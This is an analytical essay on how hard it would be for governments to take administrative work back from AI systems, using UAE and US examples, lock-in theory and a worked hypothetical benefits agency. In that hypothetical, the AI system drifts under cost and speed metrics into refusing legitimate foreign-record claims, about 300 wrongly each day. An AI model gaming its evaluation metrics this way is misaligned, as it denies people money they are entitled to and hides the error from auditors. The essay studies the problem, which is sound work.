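# Why automating government administration would be hard to reverse

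## Handing administration to AI and taking it back

Government administration is the part of government that applies rules to individual cases. When a parliament decides that people too ill to work should have an income, officials use each applicant's medical records to decide whether that person is too ill to work. They also pay out the money, issue permits and passports, inspect kitchens and building sites, and hear complaints from people who think they got the wrong answer. Some governments now plan to hand a large share of this work to AI systems. If those systems later stop doing what the law intends, elected authorities will want to take the work back, but they may not be able to.

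A minister responsible for a large backlog of claims has an obvious reason to want a machine that clears it. At the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, 911,000 first-time disability claims were awaiting a decision on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026). A first decision took 185 days on average. Another 358,000 people were waiting for a hearing, which applicants can request after a refusal. Since January 2025, the agency had lost nearly 8,000 more employees than it had hired.

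Politicians rarely decide individual cases. Parliament writes the statute that sets who is entitled to what, and its budget determines how many officials there are and how carefully they can examine each case. Ministers appoint the heads of agencies. Auditors pull files and check them against the rules. Courts overturn unlawful decisions one claimant at a time, and a good ruling changes how an agency treats similar claims afterward. All of these controls work through officials, so a new statute changes nothing until officials have read it, argued about what it means and begun to decide differently.

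Delegation means having another body or system carry out a public task while the government keeps legal responsibility for it. Long before AI, governments delegated tasks to contractors, municipalities and agencies at arm's length from any minister. The standing worry is drift, a growing gap between what an administration does and what the law and elected authorities intend. Human offices drift too. A benefits office under pressure to clear its backlog may start rejecting incomplete forms instead of telephoning applicants as it used to, even though no law has changed. Reversing delegation to an AI system means ending the system's control of the task.

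### Assisting officials or taking their place

Software that summarises a medical file for a caseworker could, with a few more permissions, decide the case in the caseworker's place and send out a refusal. AI-run administration is this second use on a large scale, in which AI systems carry out casework and make routine decisions while people set the goals and handle few or no cases.

Many arrangements fall in between. Two McKinsey partners suggest in FedScoop's *Federal AI is moving past the pilot phase* that AI could handle routine benefit claims in a single pass and leave the edge cases to caseworkers. Officials would still decide real cases, though fewer, and a person or a system would have to judge which cases are routine.

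US federal rules class an AI use as "high-impact" when its output is the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies marked in 2024 as affecting rights or safety but did not mark in 2025 as high-impact. Nine of them were law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. For more than half of the 32, the agencies' reason was that the AI output was not the principal basis for a decision. That may well be right, but it depends on how much officials add to the AI's suggestions, which an agency can't establish by filling in a form.

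Staff shortages can also turn a system that assists officials into one that replaces their judgment, without anyone choosing this. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said it was "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, checking the AI's work as it goes, because the department no longer had the resources. K. Sophie Will (2026) reported his remarks in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. Rojas wanted agents with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of the networks they run on. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping people in the loop. Rojas was talking about IT security, not benefit claims, so his remark is weak evidence about casework. But the pressure would be much the same there, because once too few people are left to check the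 system's output, that output becomes the decision, even if the procedure manual describes it differently.

### What governments have announced and what is running

As a baseline, 70% of the countries covered by the OECD's 2023 index had used AI to improve internal processes, and 33% had used it to improve the design and implementation of policy, according to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*. The OECD judged that none of this had yet transformed government.

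The United Arab Emirates wants to go much further. In April 2026 its cabinet announced that half of government services would run on AI agents within two years, as The National reported in *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*. The official documents call this "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out a chain of steps on their own (looking up a record, filling in a form, taking a payment), whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" across half of government sectors and services. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how fast they adopt it.

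In May the cabinet approved a first list of services to convert and a plan to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new joiners, to use agentic AI (Dubai Media Office, *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*). Neither this text nor the April one sets a target for job cuts, although the April one lists lower operating costs among the aims. For reversal, keeping people who decide cases matters more than training people to run agents.

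Since August, most of the federal news has been about preparation, including workshops that month and a lab for testing services that opened on 22 October. One workshop launched the strategy track under the motto "human leads, AI enables", according to Asianet Newsable's *UAE launches agentic AI project to transform 50% of govt operations*. That motto fits poorly with the April wording. At another workshop, on data and infrastructure, officials discussed a self-assessment to determine whether a system counts as agentic, Gulf News reported in *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations*. The entities that must hit the 50% target may therefore have a large say in what counts towards it, and the government rates their chiefs on speed.

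The cabinet did not approve the overall strategy and the shared technical platform, FedAI, until 25 November, seven months into the 24-month plan. Besides the 50% target, the cabinet wants to halve the time that government operations take and to improve the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90%, according to *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) by WAM, the state news agency, which gives no baseline for the 90%. Mira, an assistant through which residents will deal with federal services, is due in March 2027, starting with work permits, passports, health care and education. Two days after the cabinet meeting, the government named its first 17 technology partners for FedAI (Gokulan, *UAE's next AI leap*, 2026). It also signed up nine companies to help with the training, which WAM's *In presence of Mansour bin Zayed, UAE government launches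 partnerships* (2026) still describes as an aim.

An outsider can't learn much from the terms used for the November document. WAM calls it a strategy for "Agentic AI", while The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) calls it a strategy for "assistive AI".

Some things do run already, mostly in the individual emirates and not in the federal government. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) collects them:

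- Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences and medical appointments without waiting for the customer to ask. WAM adds that TAMM processes 95% of requests "using AI", a phrase that leaves open whether the AI decides anything.
- In July the emirate of Ajman completed what it called the country's first trade-licence renewal by agentic AI.
- Dubai's electricity and water authority counts 16 of its 21 services as autonomous. Thirteen of those are services that rely on its framework for reconciling payments.

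These services are useful, but they are among the easier parts of administration. A licence renewal has few conditions, the applicant wants the same outcome as the agency, and a mistake shows up quickly. The figures also come from the governments concerned, through a state news agency.

The United States has no single plan for automating administration, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees agencies, requires most of them to list their AI uses. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has them label each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings counts 41 agencies and a rise of 69%, which implies a larger total for 2024, so the growth rate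 is uncertain. Where agencies gave a status, nearly 60% of the uses were still in the pilot or pre-deployment stage. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the information on risk controls that OMB requires. Contractors built or helped build 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies identified the developer.

Few of those entries are agents that act alone. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that in a survey of federal technology executives sponsored by the software company ServiceNow, 15% said they had implemented agentic AI and 53% said they were exploring or piloting it. A vendor's survey is more likely to overstate adoption than to understate it. ExecutiveGov also describes agents at the tax authority, the IRS, that process requests in three offices, including the appeals office. An executive at Salesforce, which supplies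 the agents, said they will not pay out money or make final decisions. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, agents collect patient information for a contact centre.

The big benefits agencies have been slower. The Social Security Administration asked for outside ideas in August 2026 and was still working out its approach to agents that autumn, according to ExecutiveGov's *SSA, Federal Partners Combatting Deepfake & AI-Driven Fraud* (2026). Health department staff have AI models in the browser but no agents, a senior official said in a November talk covered in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*.

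None of these accounts describes a large agency that decides contested claims without caseworkers. The argument about reversal therefore mostly concerns systems that governments have announced but not yet built, so it needs a worked example.

### An invented agency and how it drifts

This example uses a hypothetical benefits agency and round numbers. The agency has 10,000 caseworkers, who each cost 80,000 euros a year, or 800 million in total. Each makes two decisions per working day, so the agency makes 20,000 a day and 5 million over a year of 250 working days. An AI system that can do all of this work costs 100 million euros a year. If the government buys the system and abolishes the caseworkers' posts, it saves 700 million euros a year, and the cost per decision falls from 160 euros to 20.

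Now suppose that one claim in twenty, or 1,000 a day, is hard to check because the applicant worked abroad or for an employer that has since closed. The law clearly requires the agency to write for old records and wait for them. Suppose also that when caseworkers handled these claims, they refused 500 a day and made no mistakes.

The ministry judges the system by cost per decision, speed, and how much money is paid to people who aren't entitled to it. A refusal for "insufficient evidence" does well on all three because it closes the case the same day and can never turn out to be an overpayment. At each update, the version that refuses slightly more of the awkward claims scores slightly better, so the supplier installs it. Although nobody intends this, after two years the system refuses 800 of the 1,000 claims, which makes 300 wrong refusals a day, or 75,000 a year.

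This is drift, and it is hard for overseers to detect. The agency's overall refusal rate has risen by only one and a half percentage points. A random sample of 400 decisions would include about six of the wrong ones on average, and an auditor would have to get the foreign records to identify them. Some applicants win their money on appeal, but the system keeps refusing the others unless somebody changes it. Parliament has nothing to amend, because the statute already requires the right decisions.

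### Three ways back

Suppose the minister finds out anyway. Agencies may not be prepared even to switch the system off. Fewer than a third of US federal agencies have a documented kill-switch procedure for AI agents, according to *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, a trade-press article from PYMNTS. Switching it off would also not complete the reversal, because 20,000 new claims would arrive the next morning and somebody or something would have to decide them. There are three candidates.

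Rollback restores an earlier version of the same system, which could take only days if the supplier has kept that version in working order. Choosing the version is harder. The system drifted in small steps, so there may be no clear point to return to, and a version from two years ago won't include changes in the law since then.

Replacement means switching to another AI system or supplier. The agency has to write a specification, run a tender, move its records and test the new system, which is slow but familiar work for a government. If the ministry keeps rewarding cheap, fast decisions with few overpayments, the new system may well end up behaving like the old one.

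Return to staff means that human officials decide the cases again. It is the only one of the three options that ends the reliance on AI for the decisions, and it is the hardest. Rollback and replacement leave the agency's size and budget roughly as they were. Return to staff needs 10,000 people who know the rules, and the government abolished their posts to save 700 million euros, which it has probably since spent on something else. New staff would also arrive gradually. If the agency hires and trains 1,000 caseworkers, they can make 2,000 decisions a day. The other 18,000 cases a day either stay with the system that the minister no longer trusts or join a backlog that grows by 360,000 in a month of twenty working days.

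It would be far cheaper to return only the 1,000 claims a day that are costly to check to people. Even if those claims took twice as long as the average case, the agency would need 1,000 posts and 80 million euros a year. This assumes that the agency can identify these claims and still has someone who can teach new staff to decide them.

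## The case that automation is hard to undo

The invented benefits agency could legally rehire its caseworkers. But people who think automation is nearly irreversible argue that going back gets more expensive every year, until a government that would have done it in the second year refuses to in the eighth. A mechanism like this, which makes a step easy to take but expensive to reverse, is called a ratchet.

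The claim that automation is hard to undo rests on path dependence, a social science theory older than the AI systems it now covers. The theory holds that earlier choices make later ones easier or harder, so history limits what a government can now choose. The usual explanation is increasing returns, which means that each step along a path makes the next step on the same path more attractive.

### Urns and benefit offices

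*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates increasing returns with a Polya urn, which starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, and the chance of another red is two in three. After a second red the chance is three in four, and after a third it is four in five. The chance of drawing three reds in a row from the start is one in four, compared with one in eight for three heads in a row with a fair coin.

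Early draws matter this much because the urn is still nearly empty. Once it holds 800 red balls and 200 black ones, another black ball lowers the red share only from 80% to 79.9%. The share settles in every trial, but it can settle almost anywhere, and nobody can predict where.

Both colours survive in the urn, but in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur described a process in which one of two options dies out. Buyers arrive in random order, pick one of two technologies and keep it. Half of them prefer one technology and half the other, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

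In a simplified example, local benefit offices must each replace a worn-out way of working with either an AI system or a modernised team of caseworkers. Half the offices have mostly simple claims and initially value AI at 10 points and caseworkers at 4. The other half have complicated claims, and their initial values are reversed. Each office that chooses an option raises that option's value by half a point for later offices, because suppliers improve it and offices share what they learn.

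While the two options are close, each office follows its own preference, and the gap between them rises and falls at random. Suppose AI happens to get ahead, 30 offices to 17. To the next office with complicated claims, AI is now worth 19 points and caseworkers 18.5, so it picks AI against its own preference. Every later office also picks AI, so its lead keeps growing. A one-point subsidy for caseworkers would have reversed that first office's choice. Forty offices later, AI is worth 39 points to an office with complicated claims and caseworkers are still worth 18.5, so the subsidy would have to exceed 20 points.

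This process doesn't ensure that the better option wins. In the published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur concludes that chance events can lock an economy into a path that may be inefficient and that ordinary taxes and subsidies can't easily change. According to the earlier paper, small subsidies don't help the losing option, while large ones can shift the whole market to it and drive out the winner.

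Arthur did not think every contest ends this way. If the gains from experience level off, the two technologies can share the market. His example is cotton spinning, where two machines coexisted into the 1920s. The ring frame was more efficient but needed cotton from a narrow range of grades, while the mule could handle a wider range. Claims vary at least as much as cotton does, so AI systems and caseworkers might coexist in the same way, but governments would have to keep paying for caseworkers, the slower option.

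### Increasing returns inside an agency

Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from Arthur: large set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. An automated agency plausibly has all four.

An agency pays up front to connect an AI system to tax and medical records, test it and rewrite its own procedures. Pierson argues that an old investment keeps yielding benefits, whereas the alternative needs a large new investment before it yields any. This gives officials a reason to keep the system even if they disregard the money already spent, as economists would say they should. A ministry that wants caseworkers again has to pay for recruitment, training and offices, while the AI system is already connected and working. In *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation*, a Regulatory Review commentary on US federal layoffs, the law professor Michael Karanicolas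 warns that officials may also keep a bad system simply because it was expensive. He adds that an agency that has lost many of its experts will find it harder to notice that the system is failing.

An agency gets better at whichever method it uses. Once it automates claims decisions, engineers fix the system's faults and managers learn which of its reports they can trust. Meanwhile, nobody is getting better at deciding claims by hand, and the staff who once could are forgetting how or retiring.

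Automation also becomes harder to undo as other organisations adapt to it. The tax office changes its data formats to suit the system, the appeals tribunal gets used to its standard letters, and advice charities build tools that fill in its forms. Each adjustment is sensible, but it gives another organisation a reason to object when the ministry proposes to change back. A shared platform such as the United Arab Emirates' FedAI could strengthen this effect, since an agency that left it would also have to replace its links to the other agencies.

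A plan to automate can reduce the supply of skilled staff before the system decides any claims. A young graduate who hears that the ministry plans to automate disability claims has little reason to spend two years learning to assess them, and the ministry has little reason to train her. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this "anticipatory disinvestment". They describe a loop in which people stop building up a skill because they expect AI to replace it, and the shortage of skilled people then makes the replacement necessary. The ministry may then need the AI system even if it turns out worse than promised.

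Markets offer some protection against getting stuck with a bad choice, because customers leave, rivals move in and owners who lose money try something else. Pierson argues that these pressures are much weaker in politics. If a benefits agency wrongly refuses an applicant, for example, she can't take her claim to a competing agency. The agency's performance is also hard to measure.

Political power can also reinforce itself because, in Pierson's account, those who hold authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, so a small advantage grows over time. Ten thousand caseworkers have a union with members in many constituencies. After automation, the union has no members in this agency, while the supplier has a large contract and the people to defend it.

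The electoral calendar also discourages reversal, because the politicians who change course bear the burden and most of the benefits arrive under their successors. When an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security in 1981, Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Pierson quotes him as an example of how politicians commonly reason, and considers only his candour unusual.

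Political rules also favour the existing arrangement. The people who write them often make change difficult on purpose, to bind their opponents or to make their own promises credible. A minister can let a software contract lapse, but to bring back 10,000 officials she needs approval from the finance ministry and probably a vote in parliament, and her request must compete with everything the savings now pay for.

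All of this is theory, and Pierson's historical evidence is weaker than the argument. He cites Theda Skocpol's survey of 58 mass-membership associations in the United States. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1% of the population as members (0.5% for single-sex groups) for at least five decades. That is impressive persistence, but members may have stayed because they still liked the association. Evidence that an agency is locked in would have to show that it would be better off with a different arrangement and that the difficulty of switching prevents the change.

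### When a return to staff stops paying

A rough calculation makes the cost argument easier to examine. Suppose that each of the invented agency's 75,000 wrong refusals a year does harm worth 12,000 euros to applicants and the people who support them. The yearly harm, h, is then 900 million euros. Returning to staff ends this harm but gives up the yearly saving, s, of 700 million. It also has a one-off cost, S, which covers recruitment, training, offices and a period in which both systems run side by side. A government that looks T years ahead gains from going back if

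(h − s) × T > S

Each additional year a government looks ahead therefore adds 200 million euros to the benefits it counts from going back. Let S be 500 million in year 2, when many former caseworkers could still return, and 1,500 million in year 8, when few could. A government with a four-year horizon counts 800 million in benefits, so it goes back in year 2 but not in year 8, although the system does the same harm in both years. With a ten-year horizon, it counts 2,000 million and would go back in either year. The politician in Pierson's own example, who faces re-election in two years, would count only 400 million and would not go back even in year 2.

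As going back gets more expensive, a government will also tolerate more harm before doing it. With a four-year horizon, going back in year 2 pays off once the harm exceeds 825 million euros a year, or about 69,000 wrong refusals. By year 8 the threshold is 1,075 million euros a year, or about 90,000 wrong refusals.

The result depends heavily on who weighs the harm against the saving. The saving shows up in the budget, while most of the harm falls on people who were refused money. If a minister values a euro of harm to applicants at 75 cents, h drops to 675 million, which is less than the saving, and no horizon is long enough to justify going back. Such a minister would keep the system even if going back cost nothing, so this isn't lock-in. It looks the same as lock-in from outside, but it needs a different remedy.

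The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the agency returns either all claims to staff or none. It could return only the 1,000 hard claims a day, for about 80 million euros a year. If that ended the wrong refusals, the agency would gain 820 million a year and recover even a one-off cost of 1,500 million in less than two years. Pessimists will reply that automation erodes the agency's ability to identify and decide those claims.

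### States that need fewer people

The discussion so far has been about a government that wants its work back and only has to decide whether it can afford it. Kulveit and colleagues raise the more basic worry that a state no longer dependent on people will have less reason to care what they want.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that states have always needed their citizens to pay taxes, serve in armies and police forces, and staff the administration. They think this dependence may do more to steer governments than elections do, although elections are more visible. Rulers build schools when they need educated workers, and they have to listen to the people whose taxes they need. Even a dictator has to keep his police on his side. Officials apply the law with discretion and can question an order or refuse to carry it out.

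AI could remove these needs one at a time, and governments have reasons to allow it. AI could make administration cheaper and more consistent, and states that compete with each other don't want to fall behind. Some governments will also like that an AI system they can control wouldn't take bribes, build its own power base or resign on principle.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, public services may be excellent and crime low. Elections still take place, but politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to find out what the law is, and oversight boards need more AI to check the AI. In absolute disempowerment, the state pursues its own survival under rules that citizens can't understand, and their basic freedoms are at risk. Either outcome can happen without an AI system seizing power, because each system can do what its operators ask while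 government as a whole drifts away from what people want.

The paper makes a conceptual argument and has no data of its own. Its best historical support is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to its citizens because it hardly taxes them. That comparison depends on the source of revenue, and a country that automates its benefits agency still has to tax its workers. It will go on needing them unless AI also takes over most of the economy. Automating even a single agency does remove officials who might object, but how much this matters is hard to judge, because officials have also carried out a great many bad orders without objecting.

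*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026), a short workshop paper, describes a "capacity cascade" that could make such a loss permanent. Each crisis pulls analysts away from long-term work, the best of them leave, and the institution hands more of its decisions to AI. Once human capacity falls below a certain level, rebuilding it has to compete for money with AI systems that already do the job, so institutions rationally decline to pay for it. In Sahoo's simulations, governments cross this threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with safeguards such as better ways to contest decisions.

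Those figures are the output of equations, not forecasts. A model that contains a point of no return will produce irreversibility whenever capacity falls far enough. Finding out whether real agencies have such a point takes empirical evidence, which a simulation can't provide. The mechanism is believable, and it resembles the rise in S between year 2 and year 8.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word "permanent" more carefully. It divides the path to permanent disempowerment into three steps: people transfer authority to AI systems, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic means of getting it back. Each step needs its own argument. Delegation alone does not establish the last one, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The invented agency in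 year 8 is still far from that last step. Its government can take the work back for 1,500 million euros but prefers to spend the money on something else. Most of the pessimists' evidence about a single agency likewise shows that a government could afford to reverse automation but probably won't because of the high price.

### The critics of lock-in

Some economists doubt that inefficient lock-in happens much. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History*, Margolis and Liebowitz (1995) accept that past choices have lasting effects and that people come to regret choices that were sensible when they made them. They do not call this inefficient, since nobody could have known better. They reject the stronger claim that people remain stuck with an inferior option when a better one is available and worth its cost. They argue that somebody could profit from the better option, for example by funding a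 promising technology while it loses money and collecting the profits later. Critics also dispute the standard examples of lock-in, including the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur called manifestly inefficient.

This argument works well for keyboards but less well for ministries. A minister who wants the work back in year 8 faces the same bill whether or not the original purchase was reasonable. And the four-year government that keeps the automated system in year 8 is doing what Margolis and Liebowitz consider rare. It passes up a better option that would pay for itself within eight years, because it doesn't look that far ahead. If the agency were a company, a patient investor could buy it, make the change and keep the gains. Pierson makes this reply more generally, arguing that patents and capital markets reward foresight in business and that politics has little comparable.

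Margolis and Liebowitz (1998), who are critics of lock-in theory, find that inefficient lock-in lacks empirical support, but they limit this finding to private markets and add that "in nonmarket contexts less is known". Lock-in could therefore still occur in government, though their paper provides no evidence that it does.

Pierson concedes that governments have one advantage over markets: they can order everyone to change at once. His example is Britain's shift to the metric system, which mainly required people to switch together, and a law can arrange that. The same power would help coordinate a reversal of automation, since a law could make the tax office and the tribunal change their formats back on the same day. But it wouldn't restore lost skills, such as caseworkers' ability to read a foreign employment record.

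Another objection is that institutions are less rigid than talk of lock-in suggests, as Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Beyond Continuity* (2005). Large changes often happen gradually, as governments add new rules to old ones or give an existing body a new purpose. On this view, the choice between staying with automation and paying 1,500 million euros is artificial. A ministry could set up a human team for foreign records one year and another for disputed medical evidence the next, without needing to make a drastic decision at any step.

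Pessimists have a partial answer to this. Gradual change of this sort usually depends on people inside the institution who have some room to interpret its rules. In an office full of caseworkers, a court ruling and new guidance can change practice over a few years. AI-run administration has few such people, and its gradual changes come mostly through a supplier's software updates, which is how the invented agency drifted. A ministry that still employs some experienced officials could reverse automation gradually, but one that has let them all go would first have to hire and train replacements.

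## The case that governments could undo it

People who think governments could take the work back point out that human bureaucracies are hard to change too. They also argue that automation will come slowly enough for institutions to correct it, that AI will make going back cheaper, and that some of the features that make automation hard to reverse are worth having. Few people hold all four views, and each depends in a different way on there still being people who can judge a case and act on that judgment.

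### Human offices are hard to change too

Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, worked on California's unemployment insurance during the pandemic. She found nearly 10,000 pages of regulations for what could have been a fairly simple programme. One claims processor who had been at the agency for 17 years kept calling himself "the new guy" because he was still learning the job. Pahlka (2024) says in *Harnessing AI to Improve Government Services and Customer Experience*, her testimony to a US Senate committee, that lawmakers have added rules to unemployment insurance for nearly 90 years and have almost never removed any.

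Pahlka (2024) explains in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* why better instructions from the top don't help much. A law may leave room for judgment, but officials at each level read it a little more strictly than those above them to protect themselves, until the people at the bottom get a checklist. A US information security law, for example, gives software teams about 300 controls to choose from. In practice teams have to implement all 300 because no manager wants to approve leaving one out, which leaves less time for testing.

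Hiring becomes rigid in the same way. In 2017 Jack Cable beat 600 other researchers in a contest to find security flaws in Pentagon software. When he applied for a job there, a personnel officer saw no connection between his CV and the job description and rejected him. Someone advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years first. He got the job only after senior officials intervened repeatedly.

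Some of the rules thought to block change may not exist. In UX Magazine's *Friction Is the Feature*, an interviewer asks Pahlka about fax machines the IRS supposedly can't get rid of because of a law nobody can find. She doubts the law exists.

Nobody can restore an office like this to the way it worked three years ago, because nobody kept a record of its habits, but an agency can keep every version of its software and compare how two versions decide the same claims. Suppose the invented benefits agency compares two versions on one day's 20,000 claims, and that the first version of its system decided claims as the caseworkers had. The two versions disagree about 300 claims, which are exactly the wrong refusals. A random audit would catch only a handful of these. Once the comparison has identified them, 150 officials making two decisions a day each could decide them all again in a day.

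Optimists who rely on Pahlka's testimony have to add their own assumption that software is easier to undo than a bureaucracy. She does not claim this, and her testimony also contains reasons to doubt it. She says few agencies can be confident that they have sufficient rights to their own data, both on paper and in practice, and some discover extra costs when they ask a supplier for it. She also says AI systems change constantly, in ways people don't fully understand. If a supplier updates the system every week and keeps the old versions to itself, the agency has no earlier version to restore.

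The comparison also needs people who know the work, because it produces a list of disagreements and somebody has to decide which version was right in each case. After two years of new laws and court rulings, the newer version will be correct in many of them.

Employment protection also makes human offices slow to change. Public agencies can't adjust jobs and pay as freely as firms can, as Pieroni and Rossello Roig (2026) note in *AI adoption in bureaucracies*, a study of US federal staffing records from 2019 to 2024. Where an agency's workforce shifted towards occupations that AI could in principle take over or assist, the share of routine jobs fell and the share of expert jobs rose. They interpret this as reallocation of staff rather than displacement. But they measured each occupation's exposure to AI, not whether anyone used it, so the study can't show what automation does to an agency.

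Employment protection makes a human office slow to reform, but it also keeps on staff the people who could take the work back from a machine. Those people may not stay, though. The study's data stop in late 2024, before the Social Security Administration's net loss of nearly 8,000 employees.

### Slow adoption and time to correct it

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that society will have time to adjust. They call AI "normal" because they think a new AI method changes little until someone has built a product with it and organisations have rearranged their work around that product, which takes decades. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the paper.

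Factory productivity, for instance, rose little for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners first had to redesign the buildings around production lines and learn to organise the work differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating the risk that a child will be mistreated. Most used statistical methods that were decades old.

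If a benefits agency automates at this pace, its staff and its AI system will work side by side for years. Suppose the invented agency replaces 500 caseworkers a year instead of all 10,000 at once. After two years the system decides a tenth of the claims. If it has drifted as badly as before, it makes 30 wrong refusals a day instead of 300, and 9,000 caseworkers remain to notice the errors and take the claims back.

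Narayanan and Kapoor favor audits, continuous monitoring, reversible actions, and circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a set threshold. Stock markets got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every decision, because they expect that arrangement to end in rubber-stamping or lose out to something less safe.

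Someone has to choose what a circuit breaker measures and the threshold at which it trips. The invented agency's overall refusal rate rises by only one and a half percentage points, so a breaker set at three points would never trip. A breaker that measured refusals only for claims with foreign records, where the rate climbs from 50% to 80%, would trip early. A caseworker who has waited months for a foreign employer to answer a letter would know to monitor those claims, but an engineer might not.

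The argument is weaker for government than for business. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces, backed by regulation, to do much to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite the self-driving car company Waymo, which was careful and pulled ahead of Cruise, whose licence regulators revoked. A benefits agency has no competitor to overtake it, so courts, auditors and parliament have to correct it.

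Governments can also choose to automate quickly. If the United Arab Emirates meets its two-year target, it will have shortened the overlap that makes slow adoption safe. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that governments lose trust when they rush, as when New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law. They also warn that if governments move too slowly, less accountable private companies may take over basic public functions.

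Narayanan and Kapoor are more candid about the weakness of institutions in their later replies to critics. After Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast AI progress, criticised the essay, they published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). It restates their core argument that AI does good or harm when organisations deploy it, so people have many chances to shape the result. But they concede that "sclerotic institutions" are hard to reform, citing air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost. Pessimists could use the same example, because an institution that takes decades to adopt something better may also take decades to get rid of something bad.

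In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI's economic effects would be slow but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), which argues for making society more resilient through ordinary policymaking. It notes that courts and the executive eventually rolled back US restrictions on encryption software. The government did correct itself in that case, but lifting a restriction doesn't require hiring thousands of people, as undoing automation could.

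In the same reply they admit that decades of accumulated veto points and procedure have hobbled the US government. They were discussing cyberattacks and bioweapons, but the same institutions would have to deal with a drifting benefits agency. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) called institutions an important source of stability that needs serious reform. All this makes a decent case that governments will have time to correct mistakes, but gives much less reason to think that they will use that time.

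### AI as a help in going back

In year 8 of the invented example, a government with a four-year horizon would pay to go back to using human staff only if AI halved the one-off cost.

Alex Case (2026), a former senior official in Britain's Cabinet Office, holds a view close to this in *Believe me, modernising the civil service is easier said than done*. He expects AI to rebuild old government systems from surviving material such as manuals, training videos and outdated code. He is writing about replacing old IT and offers no measurements, but an agency could use AI in a similar way to prepare to return the work to staff. It could have AI draft a handbook from the statute and past decisions, turn old claims into practice cases, and answer recruits' questions while they learn.

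Pahlka would go further and have AI propose drastic simplifications of the rules for Congress to enact. That could shorten training more than any amount of tutoring, because with a much shorter rulebook a new caseworker might be useful within a year or two, whether or not the agency had ever automated anything.

The AI could teach recruits the mistakes they were hired to correct. If it wrote a handbook from the invented agency's recent decisions, new caseworkers would learn to refuse hard claims instead of waiting for the foreign records. They would pass every practice case, and the 300 wrong refusals a day would continue, now signed by people. Someone who knows the law and the work has to check the handbook, and the AI should preferably learn from decisions caseworkers made before the system arrived.

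Case complains that "gatekeepers" obstruct modernisation. These are officials who have spent their careers on an old system and are the only ones who understand it or the workarounds they built. He may well be right, but an agency would also want to interview them before they retire, because what they know is often missing from the manuals that the AI would read.

Pahlka also worries about officials relying on AI to interpret 90 years of accumulated rules. She calls this appealing in the short term but "very dangerous in the long term", because algorithms could end up dealing with each other at a level of complexity that people can't follow. If caseworkers went back to deciding claims but could apply the rules only with an AI's help, the agency would still depend on AI. Better handbooks also wouldn't help the agency get posts and money from the finance ministry any sooner.

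### When going back does harm

Unlike real caseworkers, the invented ones made no mistakes. Pahlka told the Senate that one in six eligibility decisions for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, was substantively incorrect. Including procedural errors, the rate was 44%.

If the hypothetical caseworkers got one claim in six wrong, they would make about 3,300 wrong decisions a day, eleven times as many as the drifted AI system. This comparison favors the AI, because it assumes that the system's only mistakes are its 300 wrong refusals a day. The caseworkers' wrong decisions also wouldn't all be refusals, and 300 wrong refusals that all fall on people who worked abroad may be worse than 300 spread at random. Even so, anyone who wants to bring the caseworkers back should first find out how accurate they were.

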